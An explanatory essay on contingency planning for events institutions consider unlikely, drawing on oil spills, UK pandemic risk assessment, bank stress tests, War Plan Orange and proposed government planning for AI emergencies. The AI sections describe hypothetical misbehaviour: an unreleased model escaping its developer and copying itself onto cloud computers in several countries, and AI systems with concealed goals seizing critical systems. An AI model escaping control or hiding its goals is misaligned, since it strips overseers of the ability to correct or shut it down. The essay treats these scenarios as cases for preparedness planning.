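# Contingency planning by governments and AI developers for events they officially consider unlikely

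## What it means to plan for an event you officially consider unlikely

Contingency planning means deciding, before an emergency, who will do what if it comes. Health ministries do it for pandemics, armed forces for wars, and central banks for the failure of large banks. More recently, some governments and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to do it for AI that advances faster than they expect or that people cannot readily stop or correct. Much of this planning is for events that the planners' own institutions publicly treat as unlikely. This makes the work awkward, because institutions assign money and staff according to what they expect to happen.

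An institution's official forecast is the course of events it publicly treats as most likely and bases its ordinary plans on. A contingency plan is a set of actions, people responsible and resources agreed in advance for an event that may not happen. It is a dormant plan until someone puts it into force, though it may already have cost a lot of money. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's glossary entry *Contingency planning* (2017) defines the term as a process that "establishes arrangements in advance to enable timely, effective and appropriate responses".

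Contingency planning differs from prevention, which targets the hazard itself. The examples in UNDRR's *Prevention* include dams that eliminate flood risk and rules against settlement in high-risk zones. A contingency plan prepares for the possibility that the dam fails. Unlike an improvised response, it is made before the event begins. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, an outline of the US armed forces' manual on joint planning, similarly distinguishes contingency planning from crisis planning. Both follow the same process, but contingency planning takes place outside a crisis, on a timetable that outside events generally do not set, while crisis planning is almost always short of time.

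### How an event comes to count as unlikely

Most often, the event simply lies outside a central forecast. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, had a plan for tanker spills in Prince William Sound. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) reports that Alyeska expected the most likely spill over the terminal's 30-year life to be 1,000 barrels and considered a spill of 200,000 barrels "highly unlikely". In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in the sound and spilled about 260,000 barrels.

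An event can also be left out of a risk register, the list a government uses to decide what to prepare for. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a set likelihood, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Sometimes admitting that an event is possible would contradict a government's political position. Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the UK government, which was campaigning to remain, did not instruct its main departments to plan for a Leave vote.

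"Officially unlikely" is therefore a poor guide to how probable an event is. Ministers could see that the referendum was close, but a leaked plan for leaving would have looked like an admission that they might lose. Clarke observes that a major spill in Alaska was improbable on any particular voyage but fairly probable over the whole life of the oil trade, though he declines to put a number on it. As an invented example, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per voyage gives about a 63% chance of at least one spill over 10,000 voyages.

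### Credible plans and usable plans

A plan is credible if the people concerned have good reason to expect its owners to carry it out when its conditions are met, which depends mostly on the owners' motives and commitment. It is usable if the people, powers, stocks and systems now available would be enough to carry it out in the time allowed.

Alyeska's plan came closer to being credible than to being usable. The company had agreed in writing to be responsible for the immediate response, the state regulator had approved the plan, and Alyeska tried to follow it. But the only barge that could carry floating barriers (boom) to the tanker had been unloaded, and reloading it took ten hours. Clarke found that 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant were on hand, when an effective response needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles per hour had stopped all work at the ship.

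The fishers of Cordova, a town on the Sound, improvised a defense of Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery. They pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. In its scenario for a much smaller spill, Alyeska had expected to protect the bay within six hours. Elsewhere, oil reached almost 1,100 miles of shoreline within two weeks.

The opposite failure is easier to find among AI developers. A company that promises to hold back a model if it proves dangerous needs no barge or stockpile, because it can withhold a release at any time, but it may not do so. Mengesha and colleagues argue that without outside verification and enforcement, commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint.

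### Why institutions underprepare

One explanation for limited preparation is that voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined county election results with federal records of spending by place and purpose and a database of natural disaster damage. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training, and totaled what each county received in the three years before an election. Their regression relates the vote share of the president's party to both kinds of spending, disaster damage and the party's previous share. It includes a separate constant for each county and each election year, so the estimates rest on changes within counties rather than lasting differences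 between them.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. The gain came only from direct payments to individuals; collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, produced no measurable gain. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result held when the analysis included only projects begun and finished within one presidential term, which makes it less likely that the effect was missed because voters credited the wrong president. Larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones.

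Yet preparedness appears to have been money well spent. A 1% increase over two election cycles went with about 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle and preparedness spending $670 million over two cycles, so each dollar avoided about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Later cycles bring further savings, which Healy and Malhotra shrank for interest (4% a year) and for wear (6% a year):

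$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

Here 1.17 and 1.26 are the two rates compounded over four years. The standard error on the damage estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure. The $15 is an average over past projects, so the next dollar will return less if governments fund the most urgent work first. Even a much lower return would be hard to reconcile with US federal spending, which averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

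Healy and Malhotra concluded that the votes did not come because voters are interested only in relief. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found otherwise. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention, which the paper uses broadly to include preparedness, ahead of relief, and 20% would do the reverse. The preference held up against counterarguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who also read the case for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures.

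They attribute this to how seldom voters hear about prevention. Relief follows an event already in the news, while a strengthened levee gets little coverage. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials who expect voters to punish prevention spending are mistaken.

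Both findings can be right, since the survey asked people what they wanted and the election study looked at how they voted. The survey did not use a random sample, and its respondents gave up nothing by favouring a hypothetical governor who spends on prevention. Healy and Malhotra observed real elections but had no measure of media coverage, so they could not tell whether voters were indifferent to prevention spending or unaware of it. An incumbent deciding on next year's budget faces much the same incentive either way. But if voters are unaware, publicity can help. One result hints that it might. In counties that took part in Project Impact, a federal programme in the late 1990s that involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters, the Democrats' vote changed by 1.9% more in their favour than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because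 other differences between the counties could account for it.

Attention fades quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents placed repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

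All of this evidence is about American disaster spending. The electoral mechanism does not apply directly to central bankers, who do not stand for election, or to AI companies, which answer to investors and customers. But they share the president's accounting problem, because the cost of preparing appears in this year's budget and nobody sees the losses it prevents.

### Plans written to reassure

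Weak incentives explain why organisations spend little on preparation, but not why they still produce long, detailed plans. The sociologist Lee Clarke offers an explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He calls some plans "fantasy documents", which make promises the organisation has no realistic means of keeping and serve to persuade outsiders that a dangerous activity is under control. His cases include a plan to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident and a US Postal Service plan to deliver mail after a nuclear war. According to *Mauro F. Guillén's review* (2001) of the book, members of Congress asked which survivors would be able to write letters or pay bills.

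Such plans look plausible because planners model them on emergencies they do understand. Electricity companies based their plans for reactor accidents on the procedures they regularly use to restore power after storms. Similarly, Alyeska's scenarios for oil spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels assumed the same calm seas, good visibility and perfect coordination, with lighter wind in the larger spill. Its planners expected to recover half of the 200,000 barrels at sea and another 15% from the shore. In 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Clarke wrote in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that recovering 20% would count as a success, and that no response on open water had ever achieved it.

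Clarke does not think greed fully explains this. Alyeska had objected to including the large-spill scenario, but state regulators insisted on it, then approved two pages of detail that assumed best-case conditions. A Coast Guard vice-admiral who heard of the accident said "That's impossible" and added that the system was perfect. Such plans are negotiated among companies, regulators and the public, and the people who write them may well believe them.

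How much harm fantasy documents do is less clear. Guillén objects that Clarke wavers between saying they change nothing in an organisation's daily work and saying they make it less vigilant. Guillén suspects they make it less vigilant. The Alaskan record is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Alyeska once had a team that worked only on spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the job to people with other main duties. Confidence in the plan may have encouraged that decision, but so may a wish to save money, or years without a large spill. Clarke also picked extreme cases, and by Guillén's account the book describes other disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage. Clarke's argument is useful as a test of whether a plan's assumptions come from experience with an event of that size. An outsider can often check this without guessing at the planners' motives.

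### Comparing other emergencies with fast AI progress

Much of the evidence on how dormant plans perform comes from pandemics, wars and bank failures, and some researchers now want to apply it to AI. Mengesha and colleagues propose borrowing capability-based planning from defence and homeland security, in which a government decides what it must be able to do across many scenarios instead of preparing for the most likely one. Chorev and Predd (2025) draw on foreign policy in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argue that before the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American leaders could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

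The argument for comparing these fields is that they pose similar organisational problems. In each, harm can spread faster than a government can pass a law or train staff, and several bodies that do not normally work together have to act at once. Someone must also pay for idle capacity, perhaps for decades.

The hazards themselves are less alike. Pandemics, wars and bank failures recur, so planners can check their assumptions against records of death rates, lost equipment and withdrawn deposits. Fast AI progress has no close precedent. Expert estimates of its timing differ by orders of magnitude, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and progress has already been faster than some published forecasts predicted. Even where records exist, they don't guarantee adequate preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without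 symptoms spreading Covid-19.

Clarke's warning about borrowed procedures applies to this comparison too. A plan for an AI emergency that copies the layout of a pandemic plan could be as empty as a storm plan applied to a reactor. Lessons about organisation should transfer better than quantities. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask today, without estimating a probability, who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal power would let them shut the computers down. They cannot learn from past pandemics how many days they would have, or whether the shutdown would work.

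In one respect, AI developers are more like Alyeska than like a health ministry or a central bank. They create the hazard and write much of the plan for it, and they know more about both than the officials who have to judge the plan.

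## Choosing which unlikely scenarios to plan for

Governments cannot prepare for everything, so they usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those that score highest on both. The UK ranks its risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, compiles it from other departments' entries. The 2026 edition of the public version, the National Risk Register, covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

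### How the UK ranks its risks

The department responsible for a risk first describes a reasonable worst case, the worst form of the event that is still plausible. It estimates the chance that this will occur at least once within a set number of years, then scores that likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), with each band about five times higher than the one below. For deliberate attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability into a single percentage. The department also scores the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combines these into one impact score.

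The two scores determine a risk's position on a grid, which helps decide what kind of plan it gets. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released internal guidance on this that appears to date from the 2019 edition. Risks in the red part of the grid were likely to need their own plans. For risks with limited or moderate impact, departments could rely on generic plans for consequences common to many emergencies. Officials had to judge case by case whether severe but less likely risks needed their own plans.

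Under the same guidance, officials put a risk on the grid only if there was a credible possibility of it occurring within two years, which generally meant a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. They could also exclude a risk because its impact resembled that of a more likely one, or because there was too little evidence to assess it, which can be true even of a probable hazard if it has not happened before. These two grounds for exclusion probably matter more than the numerical threshold, which is low enough to include most risks that people worry about.

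Accounts differ on how far ahead the UK government assesses risks because the rule has changed twice and now depends on the type of risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes two separate assessments before 2019, which the government then merged. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that, since the 2022 edition, officials have looked further ahead for accidents and natural hazards because they can assess these confidently over a longer period.

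| Edition | What it assessed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019, National Risk Assessment | Domestic emergencies | 5 |
| Before 2019, NSRA | Wider security risks | 20 |
| 2019, merged NSRA | Both | 2 |
| Since 2022, NSRA | Accidents and natural hazards | 5 |
| Since 2022, NSRA | Deliberate attacks | 2 |

The two-year limit that Mengesha and colleagues criticise is therefore out of date except for attacks. The "two to five years" in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on that plan, covers both attacks and other risks. The Cabinet Office's public description of the current method does not mention a 1-in-100,000 floor, so it is unclear whether the floor still applies.

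Scoring attacks over two years and accidents over five on the same grid can give equally likely events different scores. Suppose an attack and an accident each have a 2.3% chance of happening in any year. The attack has about a 4.5% chance of happening over two years, which scores 3, while the accident has about an 11% chance over five years, which scores 4.

In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Rees said that neither horizon suits growing dangers such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead, as far as the old security assessment had looked.

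### The influenza assumption

Before Covid-19, the ranking rightly put pandemic influenza at the top. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that a pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The mistake was in the scenarios used to produce the scores.

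Only two scenarios covered human infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, the pandemic influenza scenario had 820,000 people dying and half the population falling ill. The other scenario, an emerging infectious disease, had 200 deaths and 2,000 people ill, and no scenario fell between the two. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords in the debate on Parallel Parliament (2023) that Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in the UK by January 2023. That is about a thousand times the toll in the emerging-disease scenario, even after lockdowns and vaccines.

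The smaller scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002 and 2003 but no pandemic. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that a new infectious disease was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department still based its numbers only on SARS. The 2014 version of the influenza entry, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has also released, similarly warned that nobody could know the nature and impacts of a pandemic virus in advance. These warnings had little effect on a system that planned around one scenario.

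The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza figures left out any response because its effect was hard to predict, while the emerging-disease figures were based on the assumption that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build nationwide testing and tracing. No one assessed the risks of the response itself, either. In April 2022, a government board noted that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the assessments still lacked a full analysis of such measures.

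From 2008 to 2019, the assessments also repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans from individual health agencies. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that it was unreasonable to plan for everything. She said her unit lacked the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios and the system relied on adapting general capabilities quickly. Her defence is partly reasonable, since experts across the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. But one more scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza, would have closed the gap, and SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could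 infect people. The Inquiry concluded that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable.

It recommended moving away from single reasonable worst cases towards a wider range of scenarios. It also recommended that planners give likelihood less weight, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised in 2021, and start from what the country could do. The same virus is a smaller risk to a country that can test, trace and isolate at scale.

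The government has made some of these changes. A generic pandemic replaced influenza in the 2022 edition, and the current plans allow for all five routes of transmission. The UK Health Security Agency now writes its own reasonable worst cases for health hazards (*Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition*, 2025). In July 2025 the UK government (2025) reported starting a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that starts from capabilities. Some risks now have several scenarios; flooding, for example, has three.

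As of July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to make the main reform, which is for the NSRA to consider multiple scenarios for each risk. Changes are due from 2027. Meanwhile, in the 2026 register's worst case for "disease X", an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, the same share as in the 2014 influenza scenario. The accompanying guide does say that the true share could be higher or lower.

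### Reverse stress testing

Banks use reverse stress tests to look for scenarios that nobody thought to list. In an ordinary stress test, managers assume a shock such as a recession, estimate the losses and check that the bank would still have enough capital. The test's usefulness depends on which shock they choose. A reverse stress test starts with the bank's failure and works back to its possible causes. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank regulator, made reverse stress tests compulsory from the end of 2010.

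Managers first define failure. A bank often fails when depositors and lenders lose confidence, before its capital runs out. Managers then search for events, alone or in combination, that could cause such a failure, and judge how plausible each one is. If one is too plausible, they change the business or prepare for it.

An imaginary bank has £100 billion of deposits and £20 billion of cash and assets it can sell at once. It easily survives a test in which customers withdraw 10% of deposits. Its managers then work backwards, asking what could lead customers to withdraw more than 20% within days. They discover that technology companies with the same few investors hold 30% of the deposits, so the bank would fail if those companies withdrew slightly more than two-thirds of their money at once. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar weakness, and in March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in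 one day.

A health ministry could do the same by starting from a country that has closed its schools and workplaces for months and asking what kind of disease would drive ministers to do that. One answer is a virus, not necessarily influenza, that has no vaccine and spreads faster than anyone can trace it. The method still depends on imagination, and managers who would rather change nothing can misuse it by choosing a cause so extreme that no reasonable person would prepare for it.

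### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a different approach for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Assumption-based planning takes an existing plan and asks what has to be true for it to work. Dewar set out five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, so that the plan would need major changes without them, and vulnerable, so that a plausible event could break them during the plan's lifetime.
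3. Choose signposts, the indicators that would show an assumption starting to fail.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

The UK's emerging-disease scenario shows how this might have worked. One assumption was that basic contact tracing would contain an outbreak. It was load-bearing because the figure of 200 deaths depended on it. It was also vulnerable, because tracers who looked only for sick people would miss those who spread the virus before feeling ill. A suitable signpost would have been a growing share of cases with no known source. Shaping actions could have included faster reporting by doctors, and a hedge could have been an agreement with laboratories to expand testing within weeks.

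Planners using this approach list the assumptions their plan relies on, so they don't need to guess which virus will come. This is difficult because people rarely recognise their most basic assumptions as assumptions, though outsiders can help. The approach also needs an existing plan to examine, so it is less useful for events nobody has planned for.

### Capability-based planning

American defence planners took up capability-based planning in the early 2000s. Planners who use this method collect a varied set of scenarios and work out the tasks each would require, such as evacuating a city or identifying an unknown pathogen. They compare the list of tasks with what the institution can already do, then choose which gaps to close within the budget. Preparing for a task that appears in many scenarios is a good investment even if no single scenario is likely.

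This makes the scenario set very influential. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security published a Target Capabilities List derived from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism; the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. If every scenario counts equally, a capability that helps only against terrorists can score 12 out of 15, while one that helps in every emergency except terrorism can score no more than 3. This imbalance can arise without anyone claiming that terrorism is four times as likely as the other emergencies. The scenarios date from the mid-2000s and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

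### A capability matrix for AI emergencies

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a version of this method for AI. To counter the bias in the American set, they decided how the scenarios should vary before collecting any. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. Each class has three axes with two positions each, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) has occurred. If several published scenarios fitted one combination, the team generally chose the most severe.

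The library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another, although four classes of eight would make 32. The team set 65 government capabilities against these scenarios. Each capability pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". A matrix of 65 by 28 has 1,820 cells, and each cell can require five judgements.

Three of the judgements are yes-or-no gates. A capability is applicable (A) if the scenario creates a need for it, deployable (D) if a competent government could improvise it in time, and necessary (N) if the response fails without it because there is no realistic substitute. The other two judgements use scales from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) run from purely financial and operational costs to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were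 barely at risk. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human survival.

The team never adds these ratings into a total. A government chooses a decision rule, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies that rule:

score = (scenarios in which the capability satisfies the rule) ÷ (all scenarios)

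| Decision rule | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Changes the course of the crisis |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Helps, and has no substitute |
| Worst case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in threats to human survival only |

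Deployability appears in none of these rules. It answers a separate question, which is whether a government has to build the capability beforehand.

The team had time to rate 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that governments could not count on improvising 12 of those 13. The share of cells that needed advance preparation was highest for loss of control, at 62%, and lowest for cyberattacks, at 36%. Governments can draw on existing institutions in biological and cyber emergencies. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were all indispensable, so Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may in effect have nothing.

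Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result held up, governments could start with coordination before agreeing how much risk to accept. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while containing the deployment of an AI system came first with 0.32, or about nine in 28. Containment was also the only family of capabilities needed for the threats to human survival but not for the global catastrophes.

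The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five require effectiveness of at least 2, so a capability that often helps a little will tend to do well under all four. The fifth, which has a stricter effectiveness test, produced a different order. The other four rules would therefore offer little reassurance to a government that cares mainly about stopping a disaster.

Mengesha and colleagues treat their rankings as tentative. Team members did the rating, and each capability received at most two ratings. Equal weighting makes the library's composition an implicit forecast, much as it did in the American list, although here readers can see the choice of axes and object to it. The matrix describes what a competent government would need, but it doesn't cover what any real government has, what the capabilities would cost, or when to act. It already seems useful for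 listing what is missing, but its numbers aren't yet a sound basis for a budget.

### Working through one scenario

The case of the unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers shows how the method turns a story into a list. Suppose the model escapes from its developer on Monday, the developer notices on Wednesday, and by Friday copies are running at three cloud companies in two countries. Suppose also that the severity is rated 2. The timetable and the ratings below are invented, but the procedure is the one Mengesha and colleagues describe.

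For each capability, the rater goes through the timetable to find the first day on which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know of it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The rater then rates the capability for that day. Detection is an exception because its value comes from being in place before Monday. Someone must already be watching for unusual transfers of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the developer must already know whom to tell.

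On Wednesday the government needs staff who can confirm that the copy is real and count the others, an agency in charge, and the legal power to order the cloud company to shut the machines down. By Friday it needs a counterpart abroad with the same power. Afterwards, someone has to check that no copies remain and restore any systems the model damaged. The capabilities needed so far are detection, verification, mobilisation, containment, joint international action and repair.

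On Wednesday, the power to shut down the machines is applicable and necessary, and it is very effective (E = 3) because every copy is in one place. Its side effects are moderate (X = 2) because other customers use the same machines. It passes the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules. It fails "do no harm" because of the side effects, and "worst case" because the severity is only 2. By Friday there are copies in another country, so effectiveness has dropped to 2 and the power is no longer decisive. No parliament could create the power between Wednesday and Friday, so it isn't deployable and has to exist beforehand.

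If the developer instead took three weeks to notice, containment would matter less, and the money would be better spent on detection.

### The UK's five AI scenarios for 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. The office meant these scenarios of AI's future as a common baseline for departments to test their policies against.

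The method dates from the first set of scenarios, in 2023. With the help of more than 70 experts, the office identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI capability, access to AI, AI safety, AI adoption and geopolitics. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Officials compared the outcomes in pairs and threw out combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, making six factors, and scored each on a five-point scale. It rewrote all the scenarios and added a more hopeful one.

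In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Open Frontier is more disruptive because freely downloadable models nearly match the best commercial ones and make misuse widespread. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while large numbers lose their jobs in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, from 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, countries racing each other neglect safety, and AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems.

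The office had good reasons for declaring the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work. Experts disagree too widely for a single figure to mean much, and a low number beside Take-Off would give a busy department an excuse to skip it. The influenza scenario also showed how easily planners come to treat one described future as the one that will happen. Every scenario in the library of Mengesha and colleagues fits at least two of the five worlds, so a department could start planning for those emergencies without choosing between the worlds. But Slow Burn rules out most of the emergencies, and a minister who privately expects Slow Burn will see little reason to fund the planning.

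The weakness of leaving likelihoods out is that readers supply their own, and nobody can challenge a probability that a minister never states. Some readers will treat the five scenarios as equally likely, and others will settle on whichever looks least extreme. The office does make at least one forecast, since its key findings include the statement that AI capabilities "will continue to increase".

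For many decisions, a rough threshold for likelihood would be enough. A preparation is worth its cost if the chance of needing it exceeds the cost divided by the loss it would avoid. Suppose a £10 million legal and technical team would prevent £10 billion of damage in a scenario like Take-Off. The team is worth funding if the scenario has more than a 0.1% chance of happening, so officials who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 20% can still agree to fund it. A £1 billion programme to prevent the same loss would need a chance above 10%, so those officials would disagree about whether to fund it. Leaving out likelihoods therefore does little harm when preparations are cheap, but departments will need at least a rough range for expensive ones.

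## Writing a plan that other people can carry out

Once a government knows which capabilities it needs, it has to write down who will use them and in what order. The people who carry out a contingency plan often did not write it, and they may have to use it years later with nobody to explain it. The plan therefore has to specify the objective, the owner, the owner's legal powers, the sequence of actions, the resources, and who may change any of this once the response has begun.

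A gap in a plan for an unlikely event can stay hidden for years. For example, if a plan assigns two agencies to shut down an escaped AI model but puts neither in charge, each can reasonably wait for the other to act.

### How much detail to write down

The US armed forces sort contingency plans into four levels of detail. The table follows the definitions in the U.S. Army War College's *Contingency Plans* and adds an invented example, in which troops have to reach a threatened island.

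| Level | Product | What it contains | The island example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Several possible courses of action | Compares sailing at once with building a base on the way |
| 2 | Base plan | The chosen approach, major forces, support and expected timeline | Two divisions sail at once and arrive in about six weeks |
| 3 | Concept plan | A shortened operation plan, sometimes with a deployment schedule | Adds ports, escorts and supply arrangements |
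| 4 | Operation plan | Every annex, the specific units and a full deployment schedule | Names the regiment that boards each ship on each day |

A few officers can write a commander's estimate, which saves the time needed to think up options but leaves almost everything else to be done. An operation plan takes far more work, and someone has to correct its schedule each time a unit disbands or a port closes, but it lets staff start issuing orders on the first day. Plans at the middle levels take less work to maintain, but a concept plan may need considerable expansion before anyone can use it as an order.

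Even a full plan needs more work when the event happens. *Joint Planning*, the 2017 edition of the US manual, since replaced by a newer one, required staff to update their intelligence, identify the forces actually available and obtain authority from the president or defense secretary. Planners were also supposed to count only forces that existed at the time, and not to assume away an awkward problem to make a plan look workable. Between the world wars, American planners had counted forces that did not exist and assumed away awkward problems.

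### War Plan Orange

In 1907, during a war scare, the US Army and Navy first seriously examined how to resist a Japanese attack. They gave each possible enemy a colour, and Japan's was orange. Their main difficulty was the Philippines, an American possession 7,000 miles from the west coast and less than 1,500 miles from Japan's southernmost naval bases. By 1913 they had settled on an outline in which the garrison would hold out for three or four months while the battle fleet crossed the ocean to relieve it.

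The First World War undermined this. Japan took over German islands that lay across the fleet's route, and in 1922 the United States agreed not to fortify its bases west of Hawaii further. That summer, Navy planners concluded that Japan could take the Philippines before the fleet arrived. Leonard Wood, the islands' governor-general, protested that abandoning them would end in national dishonour. The planners avoided the question in their next estimate, though *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, leaves open whether Wood's protest was the reason.

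Under the plan approved in 1924, the garrison would hold Manila Bay and 50,000 men, more than a third of the Army, would sail from the west coast when war broke out. The planners also wanted a single commander over both services, but the Joint Board, the committee of senior officers that reviewed war plans, told them to remove this provision. The planners objected that such a large operation could not depend on cooperation alone, and the Board repeated the order. The plan therefore had a clear objective, but no single commander and far fewer resources than it needed.

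Planners kept revising it for the next 14 years:

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1926 | Forces gather in Hawaii and capture islands along the route; all timings count from the day of mobilisation |
| 1928 | More time to assemble reinforcements; the garrison's first duty is to hold the entrance to Manila Bay |
| 1935 | The fleet advances in stages through the Marshall and Caroline Islands, building bases as it goes |
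| 1936 | The garrison holds only the entrance to the bay; the Army's own plan sends it no reinforcements |
| 1938 | Alaska, Hawaii and Panama come first; no date for reaching the Philippines |

By the Army's 1928 estimates, the garrison already had little hope. Japan could raise and transport 300,000 men to the Philippines in 30 days, against 11,000 troops, about 6,000 local constabulary and 20 aircraft. In 1933 the commander of the Corregidor defences, Stanley Embick, wrote that sending the fleet early would be "literally an act of madness". He and his superior advised the United States to withdraw from the Far East. Planners in Washington could not adopt that advice even if they agreed, because only the president and Congress could give up the islands. By 1936, estimates of how long the fleet would need to reach the islands had grown to two or three years. Planners dropped the reinforcements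 from the plan without writing that the garrison was lost.

In *Scylla and Charybdis*, Cannon (2012) judged the plans by whether the Army could have achieved their initial objectives with the forces it had. He found the 1924 plan impractical and the 1928 plan too rigid about how the commander should relieve the Philippines, but considered the 1938 plan feasible and flexible. The official history is more critical of the 1938 plan, describing it as a compromise that reflected the gap between what the country had promised and what it would pay for. The two judgements are compatible, because the plan became feasible partly when the planners stopped promising to rescue the garrison in time, while the government went on promising to defend the islands.

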